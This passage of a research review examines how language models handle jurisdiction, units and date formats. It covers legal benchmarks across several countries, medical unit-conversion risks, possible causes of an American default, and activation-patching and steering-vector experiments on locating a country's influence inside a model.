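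Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may write more when the prompt leaves out the jurisdiction because they try to reconcile several legal systems. Their figures don't show this consistently. GPT-4.1's average rose from 265 tokens per question to 2,454, but Claude Opus's fell from 2,562 to 366.

The open questions always named Hong Kong, and local professionals graded the answers from five of the model set-ups. After the researchers dropped 32 questions on which the graders strongly disagreed, average accuracy ranged from 57% to 66%. Every model scored higher for clarity, at 67% to 79%, so a well-written answer wasn't necessarily correct. Since the questions specified the jurisdiction, gaps in the models' knowledge probably explain many of the errors. But the grading scheme had no category for a rule from another jurisdiction. An answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause got 80% for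 accuracy, while one with invented content got 30%, and it isn't clear how the graders would have scored a genuine American clause.

### Old editions and missing layers in Korea

A model can apply the right country's rules but use an outdated version. In 2022 South Korea split its national fire safety code into a performance code and a technical code. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that search engines often rank pages about the old code first, and that models such as GPT-4o often give obsolete standards. The paper doesn't give figures for how often this happens.

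Korean fire law also has several layers. An act sets out the principles, and a decree, a rule and a technical standard below it supply the details. One member of the public asked the fire agency whether an open corridor counts towards a floor's area. The answer helps decide whether the floor is legally "windowless" and so may need sprinklers and other equipment. Answering the question requires reading two decrees, because the fire decree defines a windowless floor but refers to a building decree for how to measure area. The building decree measures area to the centre lines of the walls.

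Chae and colleagues built 3,395 multiple-choice questions of this kind, each requiring two linked documents. Five models got 56% to 67% right from memory and 79% to 86% when given both documents. The researchers then withheld the second document and told the models to choose "cannot be determined" if they lacked the evidence. GPT-4o did so 72% of the time, and the other four models did so 43% to 54% of the time. Otherwise, the models mostly gave a definite answer that the first document didn't support.

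Extra training on legal texts made two of Alibaba's Qwen models more accurate when they had both documents, but less likely to report that something was missing. A model that a developer has adapted to local law could therefore give more confident answers when it has only part of a rule. All the questions were about Korean rules, so the results don't show which country's rules the models would apply by default.

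### Why these benchmarks don't measure the default

In most work on building codes, the researchers choose the code in advance. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of finding the right passage, using 1,436 questions drawn from Canada's National Building Code. The search engine Elasticsearch was the most robust, and further training on the code improved the models' answers. A system like this has only one code, so it can't choose the wrong country's, but it could still give an Ontario builder a national clause that the province has changed.

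The wider field has the same gap. *MMArch* (2026) groups earlier benchmarks for architecture and engineering into three categories: reading drawings, professional knowledge and documents, and project work by AI agents. One of these benchmarks, AECBench, tests knowledge of building codes. None of the categories covers which code a model chooses, such as whether it uses ACI 318 or the Eurocode to size a concrete beam, or whether it applies American or international wiring rules to a question about a socket.

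WildSEEK's rubric for US bias covers fire standards and licences, but Ceron and colleagues report a single failure rate for all kinds of American default, so their results don't show how many of the failures involved technical codes.

Models probably have some bias towards American codes, given the results for law and medicine. But technical questions often contain hints about the country that a question about tenancy lacks. For example, a beam load is probably from an American building site if it's in pounds per foot, but probably not if it's in kilonewtons. No one has tested whether models use such hints.

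### When the wrong unit does harm

A recipe that says 350°F is inconvenient in France, but the reader can see the unit and convert it to 177°C. When a number has no unit, the reader can't see that it may need converting.

Britain, for example, measures blood sugar in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and the United States in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Multiplying a glucose reading in mmol/L by 18 gives mg/dL, so a fasting level of 7 mmol/L, the usual threshold for diabetes, is 126 mg/dL. A level of 7 mg/dL is about 0.4 mmol/L, which is dangerously low.

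Few people would confuse those two readings for long, because a meter in mg/dL almost never shows 7. Advice about low blood sugar is more dangerous. Suppose a model tells someone to take sugar "if your reading drops below 4", which is sensible in mmol/L. An American whose meter shows 60 would conclude that they don't need sugar, but 60 mg/dL is about 3.3 mmol/L, which is already too low.

Converting medical units also requires knowing the substance. According to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, the factor is 18 for glucose but 11.312 for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. Even professionals can miss a conversion error. The paper *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* describes a case, not involving AI, in which a unit conversion failed at a hospital laboratory and staff recognised only a week later that a patient's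 result might be wrong.

Naming the unit isn't enough if the name has two meanings. A US gallon is about 3.79 litres and an imperial gallon about 4.55, or 20% more. A car that travels 40 miles on an imperial gallon travels about 33 on a US one, so a British driver who reads the US figure as miles per imperial gallon may think the car uses more fuel than it does. The reply has to specify "US gallon" or give the amount in litres.

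### Which units models choose

In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models questions in English about distances, food prices and national income without specifying a unit or currency. The models' default units depended mostly on the place in the question.

| Question about | Units in the answers |
|---|---|
| Distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China or Japan | Kilometres 100% |
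| Distances between American cities | Miles 73%, kilometres 27% |
| Food prices where shops use kilograms | Kilograms 100% |
| Food prices in the United States | Pounds 100% |
| Income per person in 148 countries | US dollars 80%, local currency 17%, other 3% |

The only strong American default was the dollar, which isn't clear evidence of bias because economists commonly use dollars to compare countries. For distances, the models used the unit on local road signs. An American planning a drive across Germany therefore gets kilometres, but may think in miles.

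All these questions named a place, so the study doesn't show how a model answers a question like "How hot should the oven be?", where the only clue to the unit is the language.

Models often answered less accurately when asked for a different unit. Bui and colleagues scored answers by how close they came to the true value, with 100 for an exact match. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 scored 57 when asked for the price per kilogram and 29 when asked for the price per pound, although the conversion is a single division. Accuracy could also drop when the question's language matched the unit. On questions in Korean about national income, the same model scored 38 points lower in Korean won than in dollars.

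When the largest models worked through the conversion step by step, most of the loss disappeared, but the answers cost roughly three to four times as much to produce. The smaller models still struggled. Models that reason before answering may now avoid many of these errors. Users of other models may do better to accept an answer in the usual unit and convert it with a calculator.

Older versions of ChatGPT reported medical units inconsistently. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the normal ranges of laboratory tests. The prompt asked for a unit but didn't specify which one or name a country. For 75 of the measurements, fewer than 80% of the replies used the same unit in the same notation. This count includes harmless differences such as "liter" and "litre", so it doesn't show how often the models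 switched between American and international units.

### Dates written in numbers

Dates can be ambiguous in the same way as gallons. Most Americans read 5/4/2025 as 4 May, and most British people read it as 5 April. The order matters only when the day is 12 or below and differs from the month, which happens on 132 days of the year.

The available studies of dates don't show whether models assume the day or the month comes first. LocQA tests whether a model can name the usual date format, which doesn't show how it would read an ambiguous date. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) asked models for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025 and accepted both 18 November and 17 December 1997. Accepting both is fair in a test of arithmetic, but it treats the American and British readings as equally correct.

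*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. Its numeric English dates put the day first, so a model that read them month first, as Americans do, could lose marks. But the accuracy figures for each language combine four date formats, so they don't show these errors separately.

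Older software handled ambiguous dates more openly. The program in *Extending an Information Extraction tool set to Central and Eastern European languages* first checks whether one of the numbers is too large to be a month. If that doesn't settle the order, it looks for a clearer date in the same document. For example, if the document also contains "12/31/03", the program reads "01/02/03" as 2 January. If it finds no clue, it assumes the day comes first, and the user can change that default.

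## Do models get the law right when the country is named?

Asking users which country they live in helps only if the model then gets that country's law right. When a question names the jurisdiction, the newest models usually pick the right answer from a list. They do less well when they have to state the rule and cite the statute themselves, and their accuracy depends heavily on the jurisdiction. In a test from July 2026, three freely available models named the right article of the EU's data protection law at least 94% of the time, but the right article of Saudi Arabia's at most 40% of the time. In medicine, too, models often handled other countries' guidelines worse than American ones, even when researchers named the guideline.

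### The same facts under three sets of laws

Yang and colleagues released CrossLex in August 2026 to test whether models can apply different laws to the same events. They chose 55 legal issues that arise in China, California and Germany alike, from contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law. For each issue they wrote seven versions of the facts, leaving out words that would reveal a country. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus turned these 385 sets of facts into questions, and 6,149 of the questions passed checking.

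There are three kinds of questions, illustrated here with the case of the 16-year-old's online membership. The outcome of that case may differ under each of the three laws.

| Task | What the model has to do in the membership case |
|---|---|
| Single jurisdiction | Choose the right outcome under one named law, such as California's |
| Combination | Choose the one option that gives the right outcome for all three places |
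| Matching | Assign an outcome from a shared pool to each of the three places |

All three CrossLex tasks name the jurisdictions, so the model never has to work out whose law applies. The wrong options include rules swapped between jurisdictions, reversed outcomes and rules stated too broadly. These options make CrossLex more revealing than the Hong Kong fire safety test, where a model that assumed American rules often had no American answer to choose.

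The table shows results for five leading models and one small one. A matching question counts as correct only if all three assignments are right. The citation score (F1) combines the share of the model's citations that are correct with the share of required citations it gave.

| Model | Single jurisdiction | Combination | Matching | Citation score, single jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
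| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 80.5% | 89.2% | 12.1% | 50.3% |

The leading models made almost no mistakes when given one named jurisdiction. The percentages imply 77 questions for each place, or 231 in total, of which Claude got four wrong and GPT-5.6 got one wrong. Smaller models made more mistakes, mostly on German law. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of the Chinese questions correctly and 89.6% of the Californian ones, but only 57.1% of the German ones.

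### Why two of the tasks are too easy

The near-perfect scores partly reflect how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) answered each draft question without seeing the answer key. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if all three gave the same answer and cited suitable sources, and two legally trained reviewers then checked it.

This filter removes ambiguous questions, but also any clear question that one of the three models gets wrong. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer versions of two of those models, so they were almost bound to do well. A score of 98% to 100% therefore means that a model rarely fails on questions where three similar models already agreed, not that it gets German law right 98% of the time.

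The combination task is easier still because a model can solve it by elimination. A model that can work out only the Chinese outcome can rule out every option that gets it wrong, which may leave just one or two. That would explain how Qwen3-8B chose the right combination 89.2% of the time, even though every combination includes a German outcome and the model got little more than half of the German questions right.

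### Mixed-up countries or unreadable replies?

Yang and colleagues conclude from the matching task that models have a "binding gap": they identify plausible legal outcomes but attach them to the wrong jurisdictions. This matters because models often compare several countries when a question doesn't specify a location, and the comparison helps the reader only if each rule is matched to the right country.

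But the published scores suggest that GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for some other reason. A model that confuses the Chinese and Californian rules should still get Germany right, so a failed question should usually contain one or two wrong assignments. The average number can be worked out from the accuracy for each jurisdiction. Per 100 questions, Claude made 8.2 wrong assignments for China, 4.7 for California and 4.5 for Germany, and it failed 13.1 questions overall:

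$$\frac{8.2 + 4.7 + 4.5}{13.1} \approx 1.3$$

| Model | Wrong assignments per failed question | Citation score, combination task | Citation score, matching task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.3 | 49.8% | 48.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.4 | 46.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.8 | 39.3% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8 | 49.7% | 24.4% |

When GPT-5.6 or Gemini failed a question, it nearly always got all three jurisdictions wrong. Their citation scores fell by half, while the other three models' scores fell slightly or rose. The citation score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so mixing up countries shouldn't have lowered it. A likely explanation is that about half of these two models' replies were missing, cut off or in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The calculation assumes that the figures for each jurisdiction cover the same questions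 as the overall figure.

The scores of 40.5% and 43.7% are therefore weak evidence that these models confuse countries' laws. The errors of Claude, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 look more like real confusion, and they affected between 13% and 37% of the matching questions. These three models were least accurate on the Chinese outcome, and it is unclear why. Two of them come from Chinese companies, and all three did best, or nearly best, on China when a question named only one place.

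### Citations

A correct citation lets a reader check a rule and see which country it comes from. In CrossLex, models did much worse on citations than on answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right outcome in all the single-jurisdiction questions but scored only 46.1% on citations.

Yang and colleagues combine the two in a score they call *Grounded Joint*:

$$GJ = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n] \cdot F1_n$$

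Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_n$ is the model's answer to question $n$, and $y_n$ is the correct answer. The term in bold is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so the citation score counts only when the answer is correct. Claude had the highest average score across the three tasks, at 52.1%, followed by GLM-5.2 at 48.3%.

These figures may understate the quality of the citations. The filter had already required three models to cite suitable sources for every question, yet newer versions of those models scored poorly. The final scoring was probably stricter than the filter, for example by requiring every source in the answer key. If so, some low scores reflect citations that were relevant but incomplete.

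### Retrieval and further training

Yang and colleagues built a keyword-based retrieval system to give the models legal texts. It improved the models' choice of answer in some settings but raised the combined score only a little. They conclude that, besides having the texts, a model has to connect each passage with the right jurisdiction's outcome.

Keyword search is a basic method, though, and a system designed around the structure of statutes has done well across many jurisdictions. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested this system, called STARA, on questions about unemployment law in all 50 American states, with the state given. STARA was right 83% of the time and beat the AI tools of the legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis. Many of its apparent errors were valid provisions that the US Department of Labor had left out of its reference data. Counting those as correct raised STARA's accuracy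 to 92%.

Yang and colleagues also trained small models on CrossLex questions with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The models' citations improved substantially without a loss of accuracy, and some small models matched or beat much larger commercial ones.

This result may not carry over to new legal issues. Yang and colleagues put all questions about the same set of facts in either the training data or the test data. But each of the 55 issues has seven sets of facts, so most issues probably appear in both. A model could learn which sections of the German civil code apply to minors' contracts, then cite them when a different 16-year-old buys something else. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the training helps with issues outside the 55.

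### Everyday problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

CrossLex uses invented facts and lists of options. For *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues took 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit's legal advice forum, divided equally between housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each problem in a sentence or two, leaving out details that would reveal the place, and told three models that it had occurred in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

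Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. They recorded a minor error if the summary was right in most essential respects, and a major error if it was worse.

| City | All errors | Major errors | All errors, employment | All errors, housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 43% | 55% |
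| London | 55% | 37% | 48% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 41% | 79% |

The models were late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so these levels are out of date. The differences between places are more interesting, particularly the rate of major errors, which was almost twice as high for Sydney as for Los Angeles.

An error in this study doesn't necessarily mean that the user got bad advice. When asked how long a landlord in Los Angeles can keep a deposit, one model correctly answered 21 days and summarised the rule well, but cited the wrong subsection. The lawyers counted this as a minor error. They counted it as a major error when a model answered a question from Sydney about a defendant who flees before trial by citing a provision on an offender's application to the Supreme Court after losing parole.

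These errors look mostly like knowledge gaps. The laws the models cited most often for each city were all local, and only 0.5% of replies cited a law that didn't exist. The models generally identified the right country and often the right statute, but got the statute's contents wrong.

### State and federal law in Australia

For Sydney, the models did much better on federal law than on state law. Errors appeared in 39% of the 33 replies that cited Australia's federal Fair Work Act, and in all 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, Sydney's state. Curran and colleagues suggest that models learn a law better when more websites discuss it. A federal act applies to the whole country, while the tenancy act covers a state of about 8 million people.

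State law isn't always a problem, because the laws cited most often for Los Angeles were all Californian codes. California has about 39 million people, so this still fits the explanation that the size of the jurisdiction matters. On employment, where federal law applies, the models did about as well for Sydney as for Los Angeles. But housing had the highest error rate in all three cities, so some of the gap between the two Australian acts may be due to the subject rather than the jurisdiction's size.

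Two other factors may favour Los Angeles in the study. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the replies for Los Angeles cited only 37 different laws, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. A model that answers a question about Californian family law can nearly always cite the Family Code, but for London it must choose between several acts. Curran and colleagues also had to remove American terms such as "DMV" (the office that issues driving licences) from the posts, which suggests that Americans wrote many of them and that the problems they describe may suit American law.

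Naming the country may not be enough for Australians. The tenancy act applies only in New South Wales, so a tenant in Melbourne needs a different one. If a model asks only "Which country are you in?", the answer won't show which act applies.

### Colombian law in 2026

More recent models have improved, but their written answers are still much weaker than their multiple-choice scores suggest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions that law students and lawyers wrote and legal experts reviewed. Every prompt included an instruction to answer as an expert in Colombian law, and no model could search the web.

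On the 305 multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 90.5%, and GPT-5.4 reached 85.9%. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 on the other 737 questions, which required a written answer.

The best model's score of 45% mainly measures how closely the facts in its replies overlap with those in an expert's answers, not the share of answers it got right. A reply can lose marks by leaving out one point or adding another. A legal team that read a sample of 323 replies from across the models judged 41.8% useful to a practising lawyer, while a model judge rated only 8.8% useful. The legal team's figure is low, but it includes replies from some old and weak models.

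The model judge also checked the citations in a sample of the answers. Overall, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to the wrong law, and 1.6% referred to a law that doesn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was itself the judge, but people who checked each cited law agreed with its verdicts on 91% of the answers. A leading model can therefore cite Colombian law quite reliably from memory.

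The models did worst on exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 law on conciliation lists a mediator's duties. Web access would probably help with many of these. A few questions were unfair because they were about a document that the prompt didn't include.

Checking one chatbot's answer against another's gives limited protection against errors. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model. Some of these shared mistakes could come from applying the rules of other Spanish-speaking countries, but Manrique and colleagues didn't design the test to detect that.

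### European and Saudi data protection law

In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) compared a famous law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with a much less famous one on the same subject, Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The questions named the law and asked, for example, which article governs sending data abroad. Alrajeh asked each question in both English and Arabic.

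| Model | Right article, GDPR | Right article, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% |

The language of the question made no consistent difference. This is compatible with Wang and Suresh's finding that language strongly affects whose rules a model applies. Language can influence which law a model applies when the question doesn't name one, yet have little effect on how accurately the model describes a law that the question does name. A compliance officer in Riyadh therefore can't count on getting better answers about Saudi law by writing in English.

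Most of the errors look like knowledge gaps. The wrong citations were to other Saudi articles, and on questions that had a right answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. The models didn't simply give the European article number, whereas in LocQA some of the errors that remained after the prompt named the country were the American answer. When Alrajeh asked where the Saudi law grants certain rights that exist only in the GDPR, such as the right to take one's data to another company (GDPR Article 20), none of the 15 replies gave the GDPR's number.

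A model that cites a Saudi article for a right that Saudi law doesn't grant is still applying a European rule, and the Saudi article number makes the error harder to spot.

The models could answer that no such article existed or that they were unsure, yet they reported confidence above 80% for 91% of their false citations.

The study is small. Because of limits on free use, Alrajeh collected only 372 of the 720 planned replies, just 55 of them from Gemini. Stronger paid models may do better, and a model that cites the wrong article number may still have the rule right. The gap is still striking, particularly since the GDPR has 99 articles to choose from and the Saudi law has 43.

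### Old and new versions of a law

A model can have learned a country's law and still apply the wrong version of it, as one did with South Korea's old fire code. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) separates cases where the model cites a civil code but the earlier law applies from cases where it cites the earlier law but the code applies. Both laws belong to the same country, so naming the country doesn't prevent either error, and the model also needs the date of the events.

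### Why countries' scores are hard to compare

A model can score higher on one country's law just because the questions were easier. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models act as lawyers in 264 cases under Chinese law and 197 under American law. They told each model which legal system to apply and not to mix the two. The model could question a simulated client up to ten times before writing a legal memo.

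On the main score for legal reasoning, GPT-5.5 reached 0.61 out of 1 on the Chinese cases and 0.51 on the American ones, and 24 of the 26 models did better on the Chinese cases. This gap probably reflects differences between the cases more than the models' knowledge of each country's law. The American cases came from federal courts, the largest share from the Supreme Court, and contained more facts on average. To avoid such differences, Curran and colleagues gave their models the same problems in every city.

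DLawBench tests whether a model asks for missing facts, and GPT-5.5 asked only 58% of the questions that legal experts considered necessary. But the prompt already establishes which country's law applies, so the model doesn't have to ask where the client lives to work that out. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model would ask a tenant which country the flat is in.

Using the same task in every country doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. The tasks included identifying the type of court, the form of the decision and the outcome. The prompts were in the local language and the decisions often named the court, so the models didn't have to guess the country.

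In six of the test's question sets, the decision often contained the answer. A program that only searched for the names of the possible answers correctly sorted 96% of Dutch documents into judgments and advisory opinions. When Ovcharov hid those names, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on this task fell from almost 100% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve, while Claude Sonnet 5's barely fell.

Ovcharov also found a scoring error in an earlier version of the test. The program had marked answers as wrong if they contained accented Czech letters, which understated some models' accuracy on one Czech task by up to 90 percentage points. A scoring error can therefore create a large false gap between countries. Ovcharov withdrew several findings because of the error, including a claim that Czech labels were too obscure for models to understand without examples.

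Even with these corrections, Multi-Legal-Bench mostly measures how well models classify court documents. A high score on recognising Dutch judgments is weak evidence that a model can give the correct Dutch notice period.

### What these tests leave out

All of these tests either name the law or give the model a document that reveals it. As Wang and Suresh note, most legal evaluations start from a known setting, so they don't test whether a model can infer the jurisdiction. A model could answer every single-jurisdiction question in CrossLex correctly and still tell the person in Leeds that the tax year ends on 31 December.

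None of the tests includes the same question both with and without the country named, so they can't show how much naming it would improve a model's answers. Most also don't report whether a wrong answer was another country's rule. Some of the wrong options in CrossLex are rules from one of the other two jurisdictions, so counting how often models choose them would show which law they fall back on.

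The tests also cover few jurisdictions. An earlier review by members of the Colombian team found 41 legal benchmarks. Only six covered Latin America, and all six were Brazilian. If models know a law less well when fewer people write about it, the largest knowledge gaps are probably in small countries and states that no one has tested.

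## Why do models default to one country?

Several causes probably act together. English training text is heavily American, so American rules are often the most likely continuation of a question that names no country. Later training and the wording of the prompt affect whether the model gives only the American rules or mentions other countries too. Only a few studies have tested one of these causes by changing it and measuring the effect. Most report only correlations, which could have other explanations.

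| Proposed cause | What it predicts | Kind of evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly American training text | Much the same default in models from different countries | Mainly correlation |
| Little text about small jurisdictions | Errors that persist after the user names the place | Correlation, and an intervention on small models |
| Instruction tuning and human raters | A default that changes between the base model and the tuned one | Before-and-after comparisons, and an intervention on one model |
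| Pressure to give one answer | More single-country replies when the prompt demands one answer | Intervention on the prompt |
| Hidden instructions or location data | Different defaults depending on how people reach the same model | Little direct evidence |

### How much of the training text is American?

English is the language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (August 2026), while Spanish and German have about 6% each. English's share of training text is often much higher. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, give 92.65% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 89.7% for Meta's Llama 2. Wang and Suresh note that only about 8% of Llama 3's training tokens came from text in other languages.

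Much of this English comes from the United States. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found that 51.3% of the pages it sampled were on American servers. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found a similar American majority in five collections.

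A server's location is only a rough guide to a website's country, since a Nigerian firm may rent a server in Virginia. *AboutMe* (2024) instead used the places named in websites' self-descriptions. It assigned a country to 63.2% of sites, and most of those were American or British.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as spellings in "-ize" and "-ise". Across six collections of pretraining text, the American form accounted for 73% to 87% of spellings and 61% to 75% of vocabulary. Spelling is weak evidence of which country's law a page covers, because a page can describe Australian tax in American spelling. But the result fits the other counts, and all of them suggest that models are trained on far more text about American institutions than about any other country's.

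### From "income tax" to the IRS

Wang and Suresh suggest that English phrases such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies and statutes, so the model learns to continue one with the other. A simple formula shows how this produces a default:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{question}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, c)$$

Here $c$ is a country. If the question names Australia, nearly all the probability goes to Australia. If it names no country, the model in effect weights each country by how often it appeared with similar words in training.

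A modest American majority in the text can become an almost constant default in the answers. Suppose the model gives the American answer a probability of 50% and the British one 25%. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly a chatbot favours the most likely option. At temperature $T$, the ratio between two probabilities is raised to the power $1/T$. Wang and Suresh used a temperature of 0.1, which would make the American answer $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely as the British one. This is only an illustration, because real models choose token by token and can mention both countries.

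The same account explains why questions in Chinese get Chinese rules, since Chinese legal terms mostly appear near mentions of Chinese institutions. It explains American answers in other languages less well. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared models' values with those of local people and Americans. Five of six models leaned towards American values in Dutch, three did in Danish and none did in Portuguese. If a shortage of local text fully explained this bias, models should show more of it in Danish than in Dutch, which has several times as many speakers.

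### The same preference in French and Chinese models

French and Chinese models preferred American guidelines in the neuroradiology cases about as often as OpenAI's model did. One would expect this if developers everywhere train on much the same web pages and medical papers. *DiSCo* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. When nothing in the prompt indicated a culture, the models chose British options 18.2% of the time and American ones 17.0%. Equal treatment of all 12 cultures would have given each 8.3%. *DiSCo* attributes this to training data, but it compared only the models' outputs. Britain's slight lead suggests that the models favor the English-speaking world more than the United States in particular.

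These similarities count against explanations that depend on where a company is based. They don't show that pretraining text is responsible, because developers may share other material too. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public datasets for instruction tuning and later training. American forms outnumbered British ones in every dataset and made up 76% of the total. A Chinese company's model could pick up an American default from being tuned on such data. In medicine, models may also favour American guidelines because doctors elsewhere often cite them, which would make the guidelines prominent even in text written outside the United States.

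### Removing the labels from training text

A more direct test is to train models on the same text and vary only whether they are told where it came from. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) did this in *MAPLE*, training small models from scratch on news articles. Some models saw each article's web address, country and continent, while others saw only the text. The researchers then asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" twice, with a different country label each time, and checked whether the model favoured the right answer both times.

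The 3-billion-parameter model trained on labelled articles succeeded on 24.1% of the pairs, and the one trained without labels succeeded on 21.4%. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. Discarding the source of a page therefore seems to make it harder for a model to learn which fact belongs where. The effect is small, though, and the larger size helped far more than the labels did. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so chance could account for some of the difference.

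The web address alone provided most of the benefit in a related test of how well the models predicted new text. Addresses are less informative on the wider web, where many don't show a country. In a 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, 55% of addresses had a generic ending such as ".com".

This experiment supports only part of the training-text explanation, because it didn't vary the share of American pages. To show that this share causes the default, researchers would need to train models that differ only in that share and compare their answers to questions that don't mention a location.

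### Little text about small places

Models should have gaps in their knowledge of laws that their training text rarely covers. That fits the poor results for Saudi data protection law and New South Wales tenancy law, but those studies didn't measure how much text about either law the models had seen.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared models' output about 110 cultures with their training text. The models had memorised many more symbols for cultures that appeared often in that text. They also tended to produce common symbols that belong to no particular culture, even when they had memorised more specific ones. The link between frequency and memorisation is a correlation, but an experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues supports it. When they left one continent out of the training text, their models became worse at predicting articles from that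 continent, and adding labels didn't make up for the loss.

Thin coverage of a country's law doesn't by itself explain why a model's wrong answer relies on American law. A model that knows little about Saudi law could instead guess, admit that it doesn't know, or cite the wrong Saudi article. Most of the errors in that study were of the last kind.

### Finding the country inside a model

Veselovsky and colleagues studied why a model that has learned a local fact may not use it. They asked seven models two-option questions, such as whether the user was more likely to live in Chicago or Istanbul. The questions were in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali, and some began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey."

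The researchers compared scores on English questions that named the country with scores on local-language questions that didn't name it. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points. It was 35 points for Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 22 for the version with 27 billion. The largest gap, 68 points, was for a small model called Aya in Bengali. Some of that gap may reflect the model's weak Bengali, since the questions differed in language as well as in whether they named the country. Adding one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", reduced the gaps sharply.

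They then looked for the place inside the smaller Gemma where the country takes effect. A language model processes text in a series of *layers*. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. The researchers used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from one question to another:

1. They gave the model a question with a clue to the country, such as a Russian question about whether George or Sergey is a common name "here", with the options labelled A and B.
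2. They saved the activation of the last token after one layer.
3. They gave the model the English version, with the options labelled 1 and 2, and replaced its activation at that layer with the saved one.
4. They recorded the answer and repeated the process for other layers.

The different labels show what the copied activation carried. If the model answers "B" to a question with numbered options, the activation carried the finished answer. If it answers "2", for Sergey, the activation carried the country, and the model still had to answer the new question. Copying from early layers had little effect, and copying from late layers transferred the finished answer. In between, from roughly layer 23 to 30, the model tended to give the local answer in the new format. The same layers mattered whether the clue was the language or a sentence naming the country, but the language had a weaker effect.

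### Steering the model towards a country

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. To make one for Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues collected activations from questions with "I live in Turkey" and from the same questions without it. They averaged each group and subtracted:

$$v^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(j)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(j)}(x)$$

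Here $h^{(j)}(x)$ is the activation of the last token of question $x$ after layer $j$, $D^+$ is the set of questions that name Turkey, and $D^-$ is the set that don't. What the two groups share mostly cancels out, leaving the difference that naming Turkey makes. When the model later answered a question with no location, they added this difference to the activations of the tokens it generated:

$$\tilde{h}^{(j)} = h^{(j)} + \alpha v^{(j)}$$

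The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the other way.

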